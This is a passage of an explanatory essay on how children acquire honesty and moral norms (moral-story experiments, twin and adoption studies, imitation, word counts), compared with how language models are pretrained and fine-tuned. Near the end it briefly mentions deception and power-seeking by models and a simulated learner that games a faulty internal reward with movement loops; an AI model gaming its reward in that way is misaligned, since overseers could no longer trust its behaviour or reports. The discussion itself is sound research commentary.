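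Stories about the benefits of honesty also made children more truthful about someone else's misdeed. In *Promoting Honesty* (2015), Talwar, Yachison and Leduc questioned children about an accident that another person had caused. The children had heard a story about the benefits of honesty, a story about the costs of lying, or a neutral story. Most children in every group said nothing about the accident at first. When the questions became direct, those who had heard about the benefits of honesty told the truth more often than the others.

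Sai and colleagues cite a Romanian study in which neither type of story led three- to six-year-olds to confess more often. In Turkey, the psychologist Muhammed Sukru Aydin tested 176 children aged four and five for *Do Stories About Lying and Honesty Reduce Lie-Telling Behaviors in Children?* (2024) and found nearly the reverse of the Canadian result. "Pinocchio" reduced lying substantially, while a story about the benefits of honesty had no significant effect.

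The table gives the percentage of children whom researchers classed as truthful. For the first two samples, it covers only children who had peeked.

| Sample | Neutral story or none | Honesty praised or rewarded | Lying punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, aged 3–7 | about 30 | 50 | no significant difference from neutral |
| Eastern China, aged 5–6 | 8 | 36 | 14 |
| Ningbo, China, aged 7–11 | 43 | 79 | 57 |
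| Konya, Turkey, aged 4–5 | 38 | 50 | 72 ("Pinocchio"), 56 (shepherd boy) |

The Turkish result for the honesty story is only weak evidence against the other studies, because truth-telling was 12 points higher than with no story, and groups of just over 40 children are too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. The success of "Pinocchio" is harder to fit with the other studies. Aydin suggests that small children notice visible consequences such as a growing nose, and that Turkish children know this story especially well.

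The timing of the stories could also explain the difference. Aydin told them before the children had a chance to peek, whereas Lee and colleagues told them afterwards. A frightening story might keep a child from doing something she would have to lie about, but give her no reason to confess once she has done it. Aydin classes all 176 children as truth-tellers or liars without reporting how many peeked. If children who did not peek counted as truthful, "Pinocchio" may have reduced peeking rather than lying. An experiment that told each story to some children before the temptation and to others after it could show whether the timing matters.

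### Urging, appeals and rewards

In the Canadian experiment, children heard the story together with a request to be like George, and Lee and colleagues acknowledged that the story might not have worked without the request. *An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty* (Ding, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 383 children aged three to six. Stories about the benefits of honesty made children more likely to admit cheating only when the experimenter encouraged them to be like the hero. Ding and colleagues point out that children often struggle to see how a story's lesson applies to real life.

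The children in eastern China heard no such encouragement, and the story still had an effect. The two findings conflict, and nobody has yet tested the Chinese stories both with and without the encouragement. If Ding and colleagues are right, a story can show a child what it means to be honest, but someone may still have to tell her that the lesson applies to her. There is a similar problem with training a language model on fiction, since the pretraining loss treats the hero's words and the liar's words the same way.

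In the second study by Sai and colleagues, the experimenter promised 95 other children that she would be happy if they told the truth, and read some of them the story about Guo Moruo first. Among the 35 peekers in each group, 13 confessed after the story and the promise, and 5 after the promise alone. The rate with both, 37 per cent, was practically the same as for the story alone in the first study. So hearing about a boy whom an uncle had praised led to more confessions than a stranger's promise to be pleased, and adding the promise to the story brought no visible gain.

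This resembles Bandura and McDonald's finding that an adult's example changed children's judgements more than mild approval did. But a promise is weaker than a reward the child has already received. *Temporary, inconsistent, and null effects of a moral story and instruction* (Sauter, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) compared the Canadian story and instruction with real rewards. Participants reported their answers to maths problems when lying earned a larger reward than telling the truth. The story and instruction had temporary effects, inconsistent effects or none. Rewarding accurate reports consistently improved honesty.

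The participants could have learned only that accurate reports were now rewarded, so the result doesn't show that direct feedback teaches the norm of honesty better than stories do. But the experiment does show how easily incentives can outweigh a story. In the peeking game, a child who lies gains little apart from avoiding an awkward moment, while many of the lies that worry parents bring a clearer benefit.

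### Missing the point of the story

A child may also take a different lesson from the one the adult intended. A four-year-old could think the cherry tree story is about axes, or about how fathers forgive their sons. *Moral Theme Comprehension in Children* (Narvaez, Gleason and colleagues, 1999) tested whether third-graders, fifth-graders and university students understood the lessons of moral stories, and found that the children often missed the intended theme. *Moral Text Comprehension* (Narvaez, 2001) reviewed several such studies and concluded that younger children do not understand the intended themes.

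American third-graders are about eight or nine, older than most of the children in the honesty experiments. But the stories in this research had more complex morals than the tale of the cherry tree, so we can't conclude that a five-year-old misses the point of that tale. Still, the checks in the honesty experiments were mostly about the plot, and a child can remember that the father was pleased without gathering that people should own up to things in general. In the Canadian experiment, asking children whether lying was OK also revealed what the story was supposed to be about.

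Asking children to explain a story seems to help them learn its moral. In 2017 Caren Walker and Tania Lombrozo reported two experiments with five- and six-year-olds, in which an adult prompted some of the children to explain events in a story. These children were better at looking past the story's surface details to its moral and at applying the moral to new situations. In some cases, explaining worked better than hearing the adult state the moral. Explaining why something happened presumably makes a child look for a reason that would also hold elsewhere. Sai and colleagues checked comprehension with a question of this type when they asked why Sima Guang's father had punished him. Such questions may have made their stories more effective than the same stories would be at bedtime, when a parent may not ask any.

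It also matters whether the characters are human. In 2018 Nicole Larsen, Kang Lee and Patricia Ganea read picture books to four- to six-year-olds and compared how many stickers the children gave away before and after. Children who heard a story about sharing with human characters gave away more afterward. Those who heard the same story with animals that dressed and behaved like people gave away fewer, as did children who heard an unrelated book. Perhaps young children don't think that what an animal character learns about sharing applies to them.

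A later experiment in Singapore had more mixed results for honesty. NUS's summary of the research, *Can classic moral stories with anthropomorphized animal characters promote children’s honesty?* (2025), reports that experimenters told children the cherry-tree story with George as a boy, an elephant or a rat. Three- and four-year-olds who heard about the boy were more honest than those who heard a version without the confession. The story with the rat, which the children disliked, was significantly less effective than the one with the boy. If the dislike explains this, the hero's species may matter less than whether children want to resemble him.

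No version made a difference among five- and six-year-olds. Sai and colleagues attribute this to the control story, which still contained the misdeed and was followed by many confessions, leaving less room for improvement. This explanation is reasonable given their results with children of that age.

### One story and years of stories

In most of these experiments, the researchers measured honesty within minutes of the story. Both Lee and colleagues and Sai and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the effects last. There is less evidence of lasting effects from stories than from watching a generous adult, which still influenced children after two months, or from overhearing insults, which still affected their attitudes after two weeks. The temporary effects that Sauter and colleagues saw are discouraging, but they come from a situation that rewarded lying.

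Research on adults also suggests caution about single moral messages. Verschuere (2018) reports 25 repetitions of an experiment in which people could cheat after either a moral reminder or a neutral one. The main analysis covered 4,674 people and found no reduction in cheating after the moral reminder. A reminder isn't a story, so this doesn't refute the experiments with children, but it shows that an appealing result about honesty can disappear when many laboratories repeat the test. Nobody has repeated the cherry-tree experiment on that scale.

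The experiments measure the effect of hearing one more story, so even a reliable estimate would show little about the effect of years of stories. The control children had also grown up with stories, and many had probably heard of Pinocchio. One more story could have a small effect because stories do little, or because earlier ones had already taught the children most of what a story can teach about lying. At home, parents also comment on stories and children demand to hear the same one again, and no laboratory session reproduces either.

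Narvaez (2002) questions whether children build moral literacy by reading moral stories, given what researchers know about how readers understand texts. Even if their moral literacy improved, they might not behave better. In the experiment by Talwar, Yachison and Leduc, children who lied scored higher on understanding what truths and lies are than children who did not. Lying well takes some of the same understanding, so years of stories could teach children a lot about honesty and still leave many willing to lie.

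The experiments also use stories with one clear lesson, while the stories on a child's bookshelf are more mixed. Aydin notes that Kaloghlan, the hero of many Turkish folk tales, is known for both his honesty and his cunning. A child who hears about him for years hears many examples of both and has to work out when to copy each.

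## Inborn motives, twin studies and children's choice of whom to copy

A child who hears stories about a hero who is both honest and cunning could copy either trait, and critics of the argument from observation say that inborn drives settle which. They accept that children take in a great deal by watching, but think a child's own motives determine what she makes of it, so two children can watch the same family and turn out differently. If the critics are right, a language model could read about everything a child sees and still lack whatever turns that material into values.

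### Parents as characters in the environment

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety research, rejects the phrase "we train our kids". He thinks children learn by reinforcement, trying things and repeating whatever brings reward, and that the reward comes from inside the child. Evolution built a reward function into the brain that scores pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* places this function in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few other areas, and contrasts them with the cortex and other parts that start out random and learn during life. Parents and friends are part of the environment the child learns in, but they don't decide what counts as a reward.

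In an online discussion, Byrnes illustrated this with AlphaZero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Suppose its developers had instead made it play only against hired people, from experts to beginners. These people would affect the program a good deal, because their weaknesses would determine which moves won. But it would learn to beat them, perhaps with strange strategies that none of them would have thought of, and would not imitate them, take their advice or try to do what they wanted.

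Suppose the hired players want the program to play cautiously. They would have to wait for a cautious move and then start losing on purpose, whereas a rater in preference fine-tuning could pick the more cautious of two answers. If the program was already certain to win, it would learn nothing from their bad moves. The players would also struggle to lose by the right amount after a fairly cautious move, or to reward a style that only shows over a whole game. Byrnes thinks parents are in much the same position. A child may learn to get around them, like the child in Alexander's story who learns not to get caught stealing.

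In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes compares parents' praise with a child's enjoyment of defiance. In his illustrative example, a child might feel that enjoyment 3,000 times a day, always at the moment of the defiant thought. Parents might praise the child a few times a day, sometimes after misbehaviour that nobody noticed, and some children don't like praise.

The Go example weakens the comparison of parents with raters more than it weakens the argument from observation. Byrnes asked readers to keep the example in mind "just as much as" the picture of a child who learns the way a language model does in pretraining. A child could learn what people do by watching and predicting them, but choose her own conduct by reward. This is close to Bandura's distinction between acquisition and performance. The disagreement is over whether watching can also give a child something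 to care about.

### A drive for approval

Most children badly want their parents to like them, whereas the Go program gains nothing from its opponents' good opinion. This difference is central to Byrnes's later writing. In *Social drives 1* he divides social rewards into four kinds, depending on whether we see the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about us. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to see friends happy and unpleasant to see them suffer. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant when friends and people we admire think well of us, and unpleasant when they think badly of us.

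In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes adds that people get a faint version of this reward just by imagining approval, and guesses that some may do so 10,000 times a day. If so, a child who admires honest people could feel slightly proud of telling the truth even when nobody would have discovered a lie. The girl at the dinner table would not need to be scolded herself, because she could picture her father's face.

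This account brings Byrnes much closer to the argument from observation. A child with an inborn drive for approval still has to find out what her friends and idols approve of, largely by watching them. Byrnes says that following norms could mean being honest, ruthless or good at skateboarding, depending on whom a person admires. Parents also regain some influence in this account, because their approval is now part of the reward, but only while the child looks up to them. In his example, thirteen-year-olds copy the norms of seventeen-year-olds and ignore those of forty-year-olds.

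A reader objected that a wish for approval explains why people follow norms better than it explains why they enforce them. The reader argued that people would expect approval for scolding a liar only if they had seen others approve of it, so some other motive must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that people first get angry at anyone who stands in the way of what they want, whether or not a norm is involved. Everyone learns from this that a person who is angry at liars probably values honesty, so someone who wants to look honest can show anger at liars. This could explain why the girl corrects her visiting cousin. It fits less easily with the three-year-olds who corrected how a puppet handled rubbish, since they had only seen a stranger play with the rubbish.

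A different inborn mechanism might explain those children better. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a proposed "norm system", a set of mental mechanisms that lead people to detect the rules around them, follow them and punish anyone who breaks them. A child with such a system could care about a rule without expecting approval for defending it, but she would still have to learn the rule from the people around her.

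The evidence for Byrnes's version is thin. He says scientists have not yet identified the groups of neurons he has in mind. A reply to another of his posts, *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, attributes sociopathy mostly to weak approval and sympathy rewards. This would explain how someone can grow up in an ordinary family and know its norms but not care about them. Such people count against the view that observation alone is enough to make a child care about norms. But they don't show which drive is missing, and some grew up in homes with little good conduct to observe.

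### What twin and adoption studies find

Byrnes also relies on behavioural genetics, which he reviews in an essay called *Heritability*, where he describes himself as a novice in the field. Behavioural geneticists divide a trait's variance, a measure of how much people in a particular population differ, into shares due to genes, to the home that siblings have in common, and to everything else. These shares don't measure how much of any one person's trait comes from each source, or how far the trait would change if everyone's circumstances changed.

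Twins make it possible to estimate the shares. Identical twins have essentially the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, and both kinds usually grow up together. Call the genetic share A, the share of the common home C and the remainder E. The correlation between identical twins should then be A + C, and the correlation between fraternal twins ½A + C. Solving for the three shares gives

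A = 2(r₁ − r₂), C = 2r₂ − r₁, E = 1 − r₁

where r₁ is the correlation for identical twins and r₂ the correlation for fraternal twins. If these are 0.50 and 0.25, genes account for half of the variance, the common home for none, and E for the other half. E includes accidents, different friends and errors in the test.

That made-up case is close to what researchers usually find for adult personality in rich countries. The formula assumes that the effects of genes add up. When genes work in combination, fraternal twins resemble each other less than the formula predicts, so its estimate of C is too low and can be negative. But adoption studies don't have this problem, and they also find that adopted siblings grow up hardly more alike than strangers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Myth*, an article on the belief that a similar upbringing produces similar personalities, reports almost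 the same correlations for identical twins raised together and apart.

For most personality traits, siblings don't grow more alike from watching the same parents, as we would expect if watching one's parents strongly shaped adult character. Byrnes thinks this applies to moral conduct too, because anyone can think of being dishonest or vain, everybody has tried it by adulthood, and those who find it appealing keep doing it.

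The shared home does seem to influence antisocial conduct, such as aggression and rule-breaking, though less than genes do. Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman combined the results of 51 twin and adoption studies in 2002 and attributed about 41 per cent of the variance to genes, 16 per cent to the shared environment and 43 per cent to everything else. Many of these studies measured children or adolescents, and the home usually has more influence at those ages than in adulthood.

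Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) separated the two influences more directly by following 561 families whose children had been adopted soon after birth. They looked for callous-unemotional behaviour, which includes showing little guilt, empathy or concern for other people. Toddlers showed more of this behaviour at 27 months if their biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour, despite little or no contact with them. They showed less of it if their adoptive mothers had given them more positive reinforcement, such as praise, at 18 months. The inherited risk also made less difference when adoptive mothers gave a lot of positive reinforcement.

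The adoptive mothers' results can't be due to genes they shared with the children, though a toddler who responds warmly may also attract more praise. The behavior that helped was a form of direct feedback, so for the earliest signs of a conscience, the results are better evidence for the effect of how parents respond to a child than for the effect of seeing how they treat others. The results also count against any simple reading of Byrnes in which inborn drives leave parents with little influence.

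Observation can still matter when the genetic share is large, because genes can influence what children watch and whom they imitate. A bold child may seek out bolder friends and learn from them. If identical twins tended to choose similar friends, twin studies would count the resulting behaviour as genetic even though the child learned it by watching. Byrnes accepts this kind of pathway, from inborn disposition through childhood experience to adult behaviour.

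### Norms that everybody in a society holds

Twin and adoption studies can only explain differences between people, and most members of a society share its basic norms. Something that nearly every child experiences can have an enormous influence and still leave C, the estimated effect of shared environment, at zero. Byrnes acknowledges this and limits his conclusions to fairly common middle-class ways of raising children.

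Suppose people in two countries of equal size rate how wrong it is to wear shoes indoors, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average is 9 in the first country and 3 in the second, and the variance within each is 1. Every family in a country teaches the same rule, so differences between homes add nothing to this variance. Half of it comes from genes and half from individual experience. A twin study in either country would put the genetic share at 50 per cent and the share of the common home at zero.

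A study that pooled twins from both countries would give a different answer. The gap between the averages adds 9 to the variance, since each country's average is 3 points from the overall average of 6. The total variance is now 10, and 9 of that comes from where people grew up. Common upbringing therefore accounts for 90 per cent of the variance and genes for only 5 per cent, although nothing about any family has changed. The figures from both kinds of study are correct, but only the pooled study shows where the rule came from.

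Heritable traits can also change a great deal when everyone's circumstances change. Height is strongly heritable, yet average height in Japan rose by three to four inches in about thirty years after the Second World War (Why Evolution Is True, *How much variation in human behavior is due to variation*, 2021). Attitudes, too, can change faster than genes could explain, as Byrnes illustrates with American opinion on gay marriage.

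Some of the exceptions Byrnes lists suggest what a shared upbringing does influence. Siblings raised together strongly resemble each other in religious affiliation and, in the United States, in political party, but not as strongly in how liberal or conservative they are overall. Regional accents also come from childhood surroundings. A religion contains many specific norms about food, dress, sex and charity, so it is closer than a trait like anxiety to what children are supposed to learn by observation.

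This reply still gives inborn drives an important role, because they may determine how much a person cares about the norms everyone knows. It also doesn't show that observation is the source of shared norms. If every parent in a country corrected every child for wearing shoes indoors, a twin study would not detect the effect of those corrections, just as it would not detect the effect of years of watching people leave their shoes at the door.

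### Whether infants prefer helpers

If some moral preferences are inborn, they might appear before a child has had much chance to learn them. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported such a preference in 2007. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down, and an experimenter then offered the infant both characters. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

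Other laboratories have had trouble replicating this result. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice tried to repeat a related puppet show, in which a puppet needed help to open a box. In the original, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose the helper, but neither attempt reproduced the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers*, repeated the 2007 study with detailed advice from Hamlin. Half of their infants, 16 of 32, reached for the helper.

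The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that repeat well-known infant studies and pool their samples. Its fourth project, reported in *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025), used the hill scene with infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and included 567 in the analysis. In the social version, 49.34 per cent chose the helper. In a version where the characters pushed an object that wasn't alive, 55.85 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

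If about half of the 567 infants saw the social version, the margin of error is around six percentage points either way. That rules out a preference in this procedure close to the one in the original study, where 26 of 28 infants chose the helper, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The result also doesn't show that infants are indifferent to helping in general, since they may not understand the hill scene or may reach for one character for some unrelated reason. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, infants looked longer at helpers in a different scene that involved a ball. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach, but switching to another measure after several failures also makes a false positive more likely.

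*What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of the consortium's first decade, concludes that larger samples alone can't fix the limitations of current methods for studying infants. For now, the hill experiment gives little support to an inborn moral preference. But Byrnes's objection doesn't depend on one, because a child could be born wanting approval without having any preference between the shapes on the hill. And even if a six-month-old did prefer helpers, she could have learned to during half a year with people who helped her.

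### Whom children copy

Children copy some people more than others, which is better evidence that they bring something of their own to what they watch. Norbert Zmyj and colleagues (2010) showed 14-month-olds an adult who handled familiar objects either competently or incompetently. The adult then switched on a lamp with his forehead. The infants copied him more often if he had seemed competent. Similarly, in the study with the puppet Max, three-year-olds defended an adult's way of using an object more often when the adult had seemed to know what it was for.

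A child who can't judge competence directly can go by whom other people pay attention to. Maciej Chudek and colleagues (2012) tested this by showing three- and four-year-olds a film of two adults, in which bystanders watched one adult for ten seconds and ignored the other. The odds that children would later learn from the watched adult were more than twice the odds for the ignored one. An adult who had attracted attention while using objects had more influence on how children used objects, but not on which foods they preferred.

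Children also tend to copy a majority rather than a lone dissenter, and to copy people who seem to belong to their own group, such as those who speak the same language. These habits usually make sense, because something three people do is less likely to be a mistake than something only one person does, and people in a child's own group know the rules she will have to live by. The habits may be partly inborn, but a child could also learn them by noticing whose example turns out well. Children in the earlier experiments copied more after earning marbles for matching an adult's choices, so reward can change how readily they imitate.

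Because children choose whom to copy, two children on the same street can learn different norms. For example, a boy may admire older boys who shoplift, while his sister admires a teacher who condemns it. Both children see the shoplifting and hear it condemned, but he copies the older boys and she copies the teacher. A record of everything a child sees therefore won't show what she learns to do unless it also includes how she feels about the people she sees.

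A text predictor has no direct counterpart to this choice. Suppose that 70 per cent of writers in some situation defend a practice and 30 per cent condemn it. If the model gives a defence the probability q, its average loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is 0.7. So training pushes the model to reproduce the mixture. A child who follows the majority might defend the practice nearly every time, and one who admires somebody in the minority might always condemn it.

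Developers can filter documents or repeat good ones so that a model reads more of some writers, but then the developers are choosing the examples for it. A model may also come to treat some sources as more reliable. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that their fine-tuned language models adopted new definitions more readily when the definitions carried a tag that had earlier marked accurate ones. This resembles children's preference for reliable adults, but the model's preference comes from what previously helped it predict text. The model has no wish to resemble the writer, though later training may favour one of the personas it can write as.

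### Learning to supply the approval oneself

A middle position is that children begin with an inborn wish for approval and then learn to supply the approval themselves, a process philosophers and psychologists have long called internalisation. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* addresses the first step, arguing that approval and disapproval pass norms on by acting as reward and punishment. The step to self-approval is harder to explain, because a learner that depends on rewards should stop behaving well once the rewards stop.

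Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated how a learner might get past this problem. The learner moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square, and loses 0.045 points for each step forward. A caregiver gives it 0.4 points whenever it reaches the green square, and it has no other reason to go there. On a trip of five steps it would lose 0.225 points, so it comes out ahead while the caregiver is present but only loses points after the caregiver has gone.

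An ordinary reinforcement learner behaved accordingly. It learned to reach the green square, but when the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, its performance quickly fell to zero. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the learner a second network, trained to predict how much the caregiver would reward each action. The full version maximises

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

Here Rₑ is the reward or penalty from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the reward that the second network predicts. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, so the predicted reward replaces the caregiver's when the caregiver leaves. With this addition, the learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

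The internal reward also helped in situations the caregiver had never seen. When learners that had practised with one obstacle moved to grids with five, those that could keep learning from their internal reward did better than those whose training had stopped, and about as well as those that still had a caregiver. In another version, the caregiver gave a reward only when a second character reached the goal, which required the learner to move a boulder out of that character's way. Only learners with an internal reward kept helping after the caregiver left.

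Internalisation can also go wrong. When the researchers trained the second network on only a twelfth of the data, the learner reached the green square less often after the caregiver left, even as its internal reward kept rising. It had found loops of movement that earned a high score from its faulty internal reward. This is roughly like a person feeling more and more virtuous without helping anyone.

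The simulation shows that such a mechanism can work, but children may not learn this way. It also assumes the inborn part, because the learner values the caregiver's reward from the start. Byrnes would probably question whether the internal reward should last. In his account, people unlearn desires that don't match a stable pattern in their inborn reward function, and adults drift towards whatever suits their temperament. The weak influence of a shared home on adult personality fits his view, while the lasting influence of upbringing on religion fits internalisation somewhat better.

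The learner in the simulation never watches anyone else get rewarded. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner say that learning from observation or demonstration may need an additional mechanism for inferring other people's values from their behaviour. If a child can do this, hearing her father scold her brother could train her internal judge almost as well as being scolded herself. She would only have to recognise that her father would say the same to her.

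Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare the second network to the reward model in RLHF. One difference is that the child keeps using her internal judge for the rest of her life, whereas developers use the reward model during training and normally leave it out of the finished assistant.

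## Counting the input of a child and of a model

According to the argument from observation, anyone who compares childhood only with preference fine-tuning leaves out most of the input on both sides. Inborn drives may determine what a child does with her input, but they don't change how much of it there is. Researchers have counted the words young children hear in several countries, and one group has published the size of each training stage for a small language model. Moral talk and corrections are much harder to count.

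### Words heard before school

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, which comes to 6 to 60 million words by their fifth birthday. Nobody has recorded a whole childhood, so estimates like this come from recording a sample of hours and scaling up.

Day-long recordings fit the range. In *Growing Up in a Digital World*, a study of 84 two-year-olds, software counted an average of 17,267 adult words a day, ranging from 4,228 for the child who heard least to 34,418 for the child who heard most. Over five years, a child would hear about 32 million words at the average rate, and about 8 million and 63 million at the extremes. The true five-year extremes are probably closer together, since the amount a family talks varies from day to day.

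Software of this kind can't reliably distinguish an adult's speech to the child from speech to somebody else. The best-known dispute about children's input was partly about that difference. In 1995 Betty Hart and Todd Risley claimed that poor American children heard 30 million fewer words by age four than well-off children. They counted only what the main caregiver said to the child, which came to 616 words an hour in families on welfare and 2,153 in professional families.

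Douglas Sperry and colleagues made similar counts in five other American communities. Bower reports in *Huge ‘word gap’ holding back low-income children may not exist after all* that main caregivers spoke between 1,048 and 1,838 words an hour to the child, and that the highest figure came from poor families in Alabama. Including speech from other caregivers raised the totals by 17 to 58 per cent. *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year* also found large differences between families, but no meaningful difference by the mother's education.

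Bower also reports that children in poor families overheard 3,203 words an hour. This figure may include words addressed to the child, because Sperry, Sperry and Miller (2018), in *Language Does Matter*, define their widest measure as all the speech within the child's hearing. Dividing it by the total therefore may not give the share of speech that was overheard.

### Speech meant for someone else

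To calculate this share, researchers have to note whom each remark was addressed to. Schick and Stoll (2025), in *Children Learn Best From Their Peers*, did this for 53 hours of recordings of 12 children, aged one to four, in Shipibo-Konibo villages in the Peruvian Amazon. They also cite two studies that used roughly similar methods. The table gives minutes of speech per hour, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

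| Community | Addressed to the child | Other speech nearby | Share not addressed to the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipibo-Konibo, Peru | 3.9 | 16.3 | 81% |
| Tseltal, Mexico | 3.6 | 21.1 | 85% |
| Yélî Dnye, Papua New Guinea | 3.1 | 35.9 | 92% |

Schick and Stoll warn that such figures depend heavily on what researchers count as input. North American children hear about three times as much speech addressed to them as Tseltal children, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Tseltal children learn language with minimal child-directed speech*. The share of speech meant for others is therefore probably lower in North America, and the three villages can't represent a home in Chicago.

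The table also gives an upper limit on spoken feedback. Much of what adults say to a child is neither approval nor correction, as when a mother points out a duck. In the Shipibo-Konibo villages, approval and correction addressed to the child must therefore make up less than a fifth of the speech she hears, and probably far less. This is decent evidence that feedback is a small part of a child's input, at least in these communities. The limit would be higher for a North American child, and it doesn't cover feedback without words, such as frowning or taking a toy away.

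### Books and moral talk

Books read aloud add few words. *When Children Are Not Read to at Home* counted the words in 60 common children's books and estimated that one picture book a day exposes a child to about 78,000 words a year, or roughly 214 words a book. Ohio State University gives totals by age five, assuming that parents read board books for the first three years and picture books after that. A child who is read one book a day would hear 296,660 words from books, and a child who is read five a day would hear 1,483,300. For children whose parents reported never reading to them, the researchers assumed one book every other month, or 4,662 words in total.

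One book a day thus accounts for about 1 per cent of the 32 million words estimated above. The share from books grows once a child can read. Frank's upper estimate for a 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week is 400 million words, about half of which would come from print. A keen reader's later childhood is therefore much more like pretraining than her first five years are.

Only a small part of this speech is about right and wrong, and researchers have measured that part badly. In *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched about 1.01 million utterances from conversations between English-speaking children and their caretakers. About 31,000 of them, or 3 per cent, contained a word from a dictionary of moral terms such as "fair", "hurt" and "help".

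That figure could be too high or too low. A word search picks up questions about whether the child enjoyed the fair, which Ramezani and colleagues had to sort out afterwards with the help of human raters. It misses a parent who says "stop" or "you must", and a toddler who says "mine". The 31,000 utterances also include the children's own speech, and the collection consists of conversations with the child, so it leaves out quarrels that she overheard from the next room.

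A lifetime total calculated from the 3 per cent would be useless, because a parent's "stop" is the kind of correction that matters here. There is still no count to support the argument's first step, that children get little direct feedback on moral matters. The limit on spoken feedback doesn't establish this either, because feedback could be a small share of all speech but a large share of speech about moral matters.

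### The stages of one model's training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They published how much data they used in each stage of training.

| Stage | Amount | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 500 billion tokens | Web text |
| Midtraining | 50 billion tokens | 25 billion of long web documents, 24 billion of higher-quality text, 1 billion of multiple-choice questions |
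| Supervised fine-tuning | about 4 billion tokens | 2.15 million conversations, used twice, and some of the multiple-choice questions again |
| Preference fine-tuning | 270,000 pairs of answers | A better and a worse answer to each request |

The documents contain 550 billion tokens, about 138 times as many as the supervised conversations. Those conversations are a little like speech addressed to a child, because somebody prepared them for the model to learn from. A child in Papua New Guinea hears about 11 minutes of other people's talk for each minute addressed to her. By this comparison, even her share of addressed speech is much larger than the model's.

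Counting tokens rather than words hardly affects the comparison with a child. Even at two tokens a word, a high ratio for English, the documents contain 275 billion words. That is about 4,600 to 46,000 times what Frank's five-year-olds have heard, and nearly 700 times what his 20-year-old with the most language input has heard and read. At the average rate in the two-year-olds' homes, a person would need more than 40,000 years to hear that many words.

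Some of the text is about the kind of system the model will become. Tice and colleagues used word lists to filter out documents that discuss AI or mention non-human intelligences in a hostile light, and the lists flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. A model trained on such documents is in a similar position to a child who overhears her parents describing her to a visitor.

### How much a preference can convey

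Information theory measures in bits what a choice between two answers conveys. If someone expected the first answer to win with probability p, then on average the result conveys

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is 0.5. If the winner was fairly obvious, with p at 0.9, the result conveys only 0.47 bits.

The 270,000 choices therefore carry at most 270,000 bits of judgement, or about 34 kilobytes, the size of a plain text file of some 6,000 words. Only 26,000 of the pairs concerned safety, and those carry at most about 3 kilobytes, or roughly a page of text. Tice and colleagues add that the safety data in post-training dealt mostly with misuse, such as toxic content and dangerous requests, and much less with deception or power-seeking by the model itself.

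The one-bit limit applies only to the information about which answer was better. The answers are text and contain far more than one bit each, and a model can learn wording and facts from them as it does from any document.

### Tokens, bits and influence

Tokens measure the length of a text, and bits measure how unexpected it is to the learner. In the earlier example of the man who pushes to the front of the queue, the word "glared" carries one bit if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 6.6 bits if the model gave it 0.01. A single unexpected word can therefore carry more information than six preference judgements, which carry at most one bit each. If the documents carried three bits a token on average, they would hold about 1.65 trillion bits, some six million times the maximum for the pairs.

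But most of those bits concern spelling, names, dates and turns of phrase. They may not affect the model's conduct at all, while a few bits about conduct can change it a great deal. Suppose that after pretraining a model could write as any of a thousand characters, all equally likely. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick out one. Real training is far less efficient, but 270,000 bits would allow for a lot of inefficiency. The model would still have learned everything it knew about how each character behaves from the documents.

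A judgement also affects more than one token. Tice and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which does without a separate reward model. In place of the reward model's score r for an answer y, it uses

r(y) = β log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

where p(y) is the probability the model now gives the answer, p₀(y) is the probability it gave before this stage began, and β is a constant. The loss is otherwise the one given earlier for reward models. To lower it, training has to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, which involves the probabilities of all the tokens in both. If thousands of pairs favour the same kind of answer, their effects add up.

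Timing also matters, because later training can overwrite what a model learned early on, while little or no training follows the last stage. Tice and colleagues found that 500 million tokens of synthetic documents at the end of document training worked nearly as well as about ten times as many spread throughout. The last stages also train the model in the format in which people will use it, as an assistant answering requests. Frank thinks training on human feedback probably explains why ChatGPT responds appropriately in conversation, though that stage uses only a tiny share of the tokens.

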